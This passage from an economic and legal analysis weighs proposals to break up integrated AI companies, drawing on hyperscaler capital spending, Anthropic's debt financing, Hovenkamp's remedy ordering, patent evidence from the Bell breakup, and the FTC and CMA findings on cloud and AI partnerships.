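The funding argument is that a parent company with large profits from search, advertising or retail can pay for a training run from its own cash, without having to persuade outside investors. Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf showed in 1984 that when managers know more about a project than investors do, investors will pay less for new shares, and the firm may turn down good projects rather than sell shares too cheaply.

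Internal funding also has a weakness, because it depends on how an unrelated business performs. Owen Lamont found in 1997 that when oil prices collapsed in 1986, oil companies cut investment in their non-oil divisions as well. A fall in advertising revenue could likewise lead Google to cut investment in Gemini.

The argument has also become less relevant because the parents' own cash no longer covers their spending. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing by 23%. It expected their combined capital spending to exceed their combined operating cash flow around the third quarter. The table shows its projections alongside free cash flow, the operating cash left after capital spending.

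| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | When Epoch AI expected spending to exceed operating cash | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Mid-2026 | Negative |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | Early 2027 | Negative |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | Third quarter of 2028 | Positive |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | Third quarter of 2027 | Negative |
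| SpaceX | Up to $88 billion | No projection | Negative |

Alphabet and Meta reached that point ahead of the trend, though one quarter is weak evidence because these cash flows are seasonal. Amazon's figures cover a longer period. Its free cash flow over twelve months fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion, even though its operating cash rose by 30% (The Next Web, 2026). The companies remain profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its life, but they have to find the cash now. They already depend partly on outside investors to fund new data centres. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder.

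Independent developers have meanwhile raised sums that once seemed unattainable. OpenAI announced a $40 billion investment led by SoftBank in March 2025, and Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 from a group led by the Singaporean state fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue. But some of the money raised by independent developers comes from large technology companies. Amazon and Nvidia pledged $80 billion of the further $110 billion that OpenAI announced in February 2026. Profits from retail, cloud and chips therefore help pay for frontier training even when no parent company owns the developer.

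Debt gives a better idea of what independence costs. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of borrowing for data centres and TPUs that Anthropic will use. Anthropic announced the programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of that $30 billion, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while another $4.5 billion of debt without Broadcom's promise pays 8.5%.

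The gap of 2.75 percentage points overstates the value of Broadcom's support, because the lenders with Broadcom's promise also get repaid first, but it gives a rough upper limit. If Anthropic had also paid 8.5% on the $24 billion, its interest would have risen by $660 million a year, less than 2% of its annualised spending on computing. This assumes lenders would have supplied that much without Broadcom's support, which nobody has tested. Google gives similar support to the rents on the data centres. In both cases, an established company's credit supports the financing without that company owning the developer.

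Some of a parent company's borrowing advantage comes from shifting risk to its shareholders. Lenders charge Alphabet low interest because it can repay them from search profits even if its AI business fails, in which case Alphabet's shareholders bear the loss. Lenders to a separate AI company would charge for the risk that those shareholders now bear, so the higher interest rate would overstate the cost of separation to the economy.

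The boom in borrowing may not last. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one part of it could spread. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimates that the largest cloud and data-centre companies will issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026 and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank also thinks AI investment may be pushing up interest rates for other borrowers.

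If lenders withdrew, a developer with a rich parent company would probably keep training for longer than an independent one. This is the best remaining argument for internal funding. But the parent companies are among the largest borrowers and have guaranteed other companies' payments, so a crisis would affect them too. Critics also object to the advantage itself. One of Ramzanali's reasons for separation, following Khan, is that companies use profits from one market to extend their dominance into another.

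### Where the extra costs would fall

No proposed split would divide a training run or a data centre, so economies of scale are a minor objection to all the proposals. The strength of the objections about stacked markups and funding for frontier training depends much more on which businesses are separated.

A chip–model split would require Google to buy the TPUs it uses for Gemini from a separate company. Few firms sell comparable chips, so the markup could be substantial unless Google negotiated a fixed fee or used competing offers from Nvidia to bargain down the price. The split would have little effect on Google's funding for Gemini, since search profits could still pay for it. AI Now's version, which concerns investment by chip designers, would stop Nvidia from funding OpenAI and might also cover Broadcom's guarantee.

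Under a cloud–model split, Google could avoid most new markups by keeping data centres for its own use, and Search could go on paying for Gemini. Microsoft would face a markup if Copilot had to rent from an independent Azure, and the ban on committed-spend discounts would raise its costs further. Ramzanali's figures show AWS earning about 60% of Amazon's operating income, contrary to the usual account in which retail pays for AI. A separate AWS could therefore pay for its own data centres, while any model business left with the online store would lose its main source of profit.

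Separating an AI company from its parent would add a markup only where Search, YouTube or Amazon's store buys AI from the separated company. The funding argument is strongest against this split, because the company would lose its parent's profits as a source of funding and the Sanders bill would stop firms with other businesses from holding shares in it. Anthropic's loans suggest that the company could still borrow for data centres while credit is easy, though at a somewhat higher rate. Research and training runs leave nothing for a lender to repossess, so more of their funding would have to come from sales and from the shareholders the bill still allowed.

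## The risk to innovation, past breakups and the FTC and CMA inquiries

Opponents of separation also argue that it would slow innovation, and over a decade that could matter far more than a new markup or a higher interest rate. Nobody can count the inventions a rule would prevent or encourage, so the evidence has to come from earlier breakups. Most of it concerns one company, the Bell System, which dominated American telephone service until 1984.

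### Hovenkamp's order of remedies

Herbert Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, is probably the best-known sceptic of breakups. His *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly* (2021) judges a remedy by whether it raises output, lowers prices or improves quality and innovation, and concludes that most breakups of monopolists have done badly by that test. A breakup can destroy economies of scale, and it may do nothing about market power. Suppose one manufacturer makes 80% of the world's toasters and 75% of its blenders. If a court makes it sell the blender business, one firm will still make 80% of the toasters and another will make 75% of the blenders. To create competition, the court would have to divide each business, which might mean rebuilding the factories.

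Hovenkamp (2024), in *Structural Antitrust Relief Against Digital Platforms*, argues that courts should start with an injunction against the harmful practice, then consider duties such as interoperability (making a product work with rivals' products), and break up a firm only as a last resort.

Hovenkamp makes a partial exception for businesses that a firm has bought, because a court can sometimes undo the purchase. Instagram and WhatsApp still ran as separate services when he wrote in 2021. Android would be harder to detach, since Google bought it as a tiny company and did most of the development afterwards. DeepMind, the AI laboratory Google bought in 2014, looks more like Android, since Google merged it with its own Brain research group in 2023. Amazon's minority stake in Anthropic would be much easier to undo, because the two businesses never merged.

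Both articles concern digital platforms and the remedies that a court can impose after finding a violation. The AI proposals would mostly be legislation and would need no such finding, so applying Hovenkamp's argument to them is an inference. The toaster example applies in one respect, because separating AWS from Amazon's models would leave AWS with the same share of the cloud market. But supporters of separation want to remove AWS's motive to favour those models, which doesn't require a smaller AWS. Hovenkamp said in a December 2025 talk in Chile that vertical breakups are "sometimes more justifiable", particularly where control of successive layers creates opportunities for exclusive dealing. The chip–model and cloud–model splits are both vertical.

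In the same talk, *Herbert Hovenkamp en el Día de la Competencia FNE 2025 (transcripción)*, Hovenkamp explained why he prefers sharing assets to dividing them. Half of Google's search index would be nearly worthless, but Google can give six rivals a full copy and still have its own. A trained AI model can be copied in the same way, but a chip that is training Gemini is unavailable to Anthropic, so a duty to share scarce chips requires somebody to decide who waits. In his 2021 article, Hovenkamp concedes that a court that orders a firm to deal with its rivals may end up acting as a regulator, and that the case for a breakup is then stronger.

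American courts have recently been as cautious about breakups as he would like. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled that Google illegally maintained its search monopoly, refused to make it sell the Chrome browser and ordered it to share search data with qualified competitors. The court in the case about Google's advertising technology did not order a breakup either.

### What the Bell breakup did to innovation

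Even Hovenkamp counts the Bell breakup as a success. Before it, Bell's local companies provided more than 85% of local telephone service, its long-distance arm had a similar share of the long-distance market, and its subsidiary Western Electric had 82% of the market for telephone equipment. Rivals in equipment and long-distance service could reach customers only through Bell's local networks. The Justice Department sued in 1974, alleging that Bell had refused to connect these rivals. Under a settlement announced in January 1982, Bell transferred its local networks to seven independent companies on 1 January 1984. These companies had to give every long-distance carrier equal access and could not manufacture equipment.

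*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022) measures the breakup's effect on patenting. Watzinger and Schnitzer counted a technical category as related to telecommunications if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974, and compared these categories with neighbouring ones where Bell had received fewer. Patenting in the two groups followed the same trend until the settlement and then diverged. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's categories than would be expected from the comparison group (95% confidence interval: 7% to 31%). That is about 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6% of all patents granted to American inventors.

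Companies outside the Bell System produced the increase in patents, and about 63% of it came from firms that already had patents. Western Electric's share of the local companies' equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. Telecommunications companies other than Bell also raised their research spending from about 4% of sales to 6%, so they were not just filing more patents on the same amount of research.

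At the time of the breakup, many people feared for Bell Laboratories, where researchers had invented the transistor. Watzinger and Schnitzer used a weighted mix of IBM, Kodak and General Electric to estimate how many patents Bell would have filed without the breakup. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this estimate, a loss equal to 24% of Bell's earlier average. But they filed about 16 more highly cited patents a year, those in the top 10% for their field and year, than a similar comparison predicted.

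The 19% could overstate the gain to the whole economy if some engineers moved into telecommunications from neighbouring fields, since each move would widen the gap between the fields without adding an invention. Patents are also an imperfect measure of useful products. The government allowed software patents and changed the rules for data services at about the time of the breakup, which may explain part of the increase. When Watzinger and Schnitzer left out software and data patents, the increase was still 16%.

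The settlement imposed both the breakup and a duty to connect rivals, so the patent study cannot separate their effects. In the ITIF podcast *Creative Discussion, Episode One, With Herb Hovenkamp*, Hovenkamp attributed the real gains to the duty and pointed out that each regional company kept its local monopoly. But the two remedies may well have depended on each other. Regulators had spent decades trying to open Bell's network while Bell still owned Western Electric, and an independent local company had much less reason to resist.

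An earlier case against Bell led to required sharing without separation. In 1956 Bell agreed to license all its existing patents free of charge but kept its networks and Western Electric. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) compared later citations of Bell's patents with citations of closely matched patents owned by others. They found that other companies' work building on Bell's patents rose by 17%. VoxEU's summary of the research, *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation*, puts the increase at about 1,000 extra citations in five years, more than two-thirds of them from young and small companies and individual inventors.

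However, the published version of the study (2020) found that the lasting increase occurred only outside telecommunications. Free patents helped people in industries where Bell did not compete, but they were of little use to an equipment maker that still could not connect to Bell's network. This counts against Hovenkamp's ordering, since the milder remedy failed in the market at issue in the lawsuit and the breakup later succeeded there. The comparison is loose, because 26 years separate the two settlements and the studies measure innovation differently.

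Watzinger and Schnitzer found that after the 1911 breakup of Standard Oil, patents in oil technologies rose by about 15% relative to similar fields. Hovenkamp objects that the successor companies became regional monopolies, so there was no reason to expect lower prices. Both may be right, since one claim is about patents and the other about prices.

These results are evidence against the general claim that breakups harm innovation, but AI companies differ from Bell in ways that could make the gains smaller. No cloud company controls 85% of its market the way Bell did, and a developer turned away by one can try another. Regulators also held down Bell's local telephone rates, which gave it a reason to seek profit in equipment, whereas cloud companies can raise their prices. In ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), Watzinger and Schnitzer themselves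 warn that a breakup can be enormously costly and makes sense only if its benefits are large and no cheaper measure would achieve them.

The risk to innovation also depends on which businesses a breakup separates. The 1982 settlement separated the local networks from the businesses that used them, but it left Bell Laboratories, Western Electric and long-distance service together under AT&T, so researchers and equipment designers could keep working for the same owner. The nearest equivalent in AI is separating cloud computing from models while Google keeps its chip designers and model developers together. The Bell evidence gives much less support to separating chips from models, which would divide the research and design work.

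### Drawing a line through a changing industry

In 1995, some economists, including Kenneth Arrow, argued for removing the settlement's remaining limits on what the telephone companies could sell, and Congress removed most of them the following year. Mobile phones later made the distinction between local and long-distance calls nearly meaningless, and most of the seven regional companies have since merged. The patent gains had appeared within a few years, though, so a legal boundary can be useful for a while even if it later stops fitting the market.

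In AI it could be in the wrong place much sooner. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, and Hovenkamp uses the Google search case to show how quickly a market can change while a case is in court. The parties barely mentioned AI at the 2023 trial, but by the remedy hearings in 2025 it had become the main uncertainty about the future of search. He said on the podcast that, because of generative AI, he doubted anyone could foresee what the search market should look like well enough to break it up successfully.

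Some existing products already belong on both sides of the proposed boundaries. Ramzanali would group rented software tools with the cloud and separate them from AI models, but Amazon's Bedrock is a rented tool whose main purpose is to provide access to models. OpenAI was a model developer when most of these proposals appeared, and it is now commissioning its own chip. A legislature could respond by letting a regulator change the boundaries, or by requiring a review after a few years. Either would make the law more flexible but reduce the certainty that supporters of separation value.

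Hovenkamp accepts that an acquired business becomes harder to separate as its owner integrates it, and some writers suspect that Facebook combined its messaging services partly to make a breakup more difficult. If Google and Amazon each spend another five years integrating their own products, splitting them up then would do more damage than splitting them up today.

### What the companies told the authorities

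The American and British inquiries are the closest thing to direct evidence on whether integrated AI companies mistreat rivals. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for public comments on cloud computing in March 2023. Google argued in its submission that Microsoft's licences pushed customers towards Azure by making it expensive to run Windows Server and Office on other clouds.

Google repeated the complaint to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which opened a formal investigation of the cloud market that October. Amazon made a similar complaint, telling the CMA that after Microsoft changed its licences in 2019 and 2022, customers who moved its software to a rival cloud often had to pay for it again. Microsoft replied that the market was highly competitive and denied that its licences raised rivals' costs significantly. Google and Amazon were in effect making the foreclosure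 argument against a third integrated company, but they wanted Microsoft to change its licences and did not ask for it to give up Azure.

The companies' answers to regulators about their AI partnerships are mostly confidential. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their deals. Microsoft said publicly that partnerships between independent companies promote competition and speed up innovation. Google said it hoped the FTC's study would expose companies with a history of locking in customers. When the CMA examined Amazon's investment in Anthropic, Amazon stressed that it had no seat on Anthropic's board and that Anthropic also used other clouds.

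In February 2024, Microsoft published its "AI Access Principles", in which it promised not to use confidential information from developers who train models on Azure to compete with them. The promise addresses one of the main fears behind proposals to separate cloud computing from frontier models, but outsiders would find it very hard to check whether Microsoft keeps it.

### What the authorities found and did

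| Inquiry | Findings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, cloud computing, 2023 | Complaints about software licences, fees for moving data out of a cloud, and minimum-spending contracts | A summary of the comments |
| FTC, AI partnerships, 2024–25 | Cloud partners gained revenue shares, some control or consultation rights, and sensitive information; developers had to spend much of the investment on the partner's cloud | A staff report, with no finding that anyone broke the law |
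| CMA, foundation models, 2023–24 | More than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few large companies | Principles for the industry and closer attention to mergers |
| CMA, five AI deals, 2024–25 | Four fell outside merger law; Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff fell within it but did not threaten competition | No action against any of the five |
| CMA, cloud market, 2023–25 | AWS and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British spending on rented infrastructure; switching was difficult, and Microsoft's licences harmed competition | A recommendation to consider special conduct rules for both companies |

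None of these inquiries ended in an order to separate businesses. In its four decisions on jurisdiction, the CMA considered whether the investor had gained enough influence for merger law to apply, so the decisions provide little evidence about whether the deals were good for competition. In March 2025, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had significant influence over OpenAI but had not gained control.

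The cloud investigation is more informative, because British law allows the authorities to order companies to sell businesses after such an investigation. The CMA's predecessor used this power in 2009 to make the airport operator BAA sell Gatwick and Stansted. The CMA's cloud panel found real harm but recommended a route that would begin with rules of conduct. It also concluded that discounts for committed spending did not harm competition, which weakens Ramzanali's case for banning them.

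The FTC's staff had seen the confidential contracts, so their findings deserve more weight than outside accounts of the partnerships. The staff warned that the deals could limit other developers' access to computing and make changing clouds costly. They did not measure how often these possible effects had occurred or compare them with the deals' benefits.

The Justice Department came closest to forcing a separation in AI. During the search case, it asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI developers, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected, and in March 2025 the department withdrew the request, citing a risk of unintended consequences. It asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

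### Partnerships as a division of labour

Barnett (2026) argues in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that the authorities were worrying about the wrong thing. Partnerships combine large technology companies' ability to raise money and build data centres with small laboratories' strength in research. Barnett doubts that OpenAI could have entered the market as quickly without Microsoft, because the investment was too large and risky for ordinary venture investors.

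Barnett also argues that these deals do not lock developers in. Microsoft began as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In January 2025 it accepted a right of first refusal instead, which it gave up in October. OpenAI has since rented from Google and others, and has undercut Microsoft when selling AI to businesses. Barnett counts 648 stakes that 13 large technology companies took in AI firms between July 2019 and December 2025, mostly in firms that make applications and tools. Alphabet invested in 136 firms, only two of which developed foundation models.

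The details are less reassuring than the count. When Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the same restructuring. OpenAI is free to use other clouds, but that commitment gives it strong reasons to keep using Azure. The argument that a laboratory needs a cloud company as a shareholder is also weaker than it was in 2019, because Anthropic can now borrow to pay for data centres and chips.

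Barnett's argument is still a serious objection to rules that ban stakes and partnerships, such as those in the Sanders bill and on AI Now's list, but it is a much weaker defence of common ownership. Barnett writes that model developers show "diseconomies of scope in innovation", meaning that they innovate better when they specialise than as part of a larger firm. If that is true, OpenAI and Anthropic have done well partly because no cloud company owns them, and their contracts show that separate firms can combine research with computing on a very large scale.

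Barnett also warns that if the law blocks partnerships, companies will do more of the work themselves. Ramzanali's bill could have this effect, because it restricts partnerships but exempts in-house computing. A rich enough developer could avoid the restrictions by building its own data centres, while a smaller one would still have to rent computing power.
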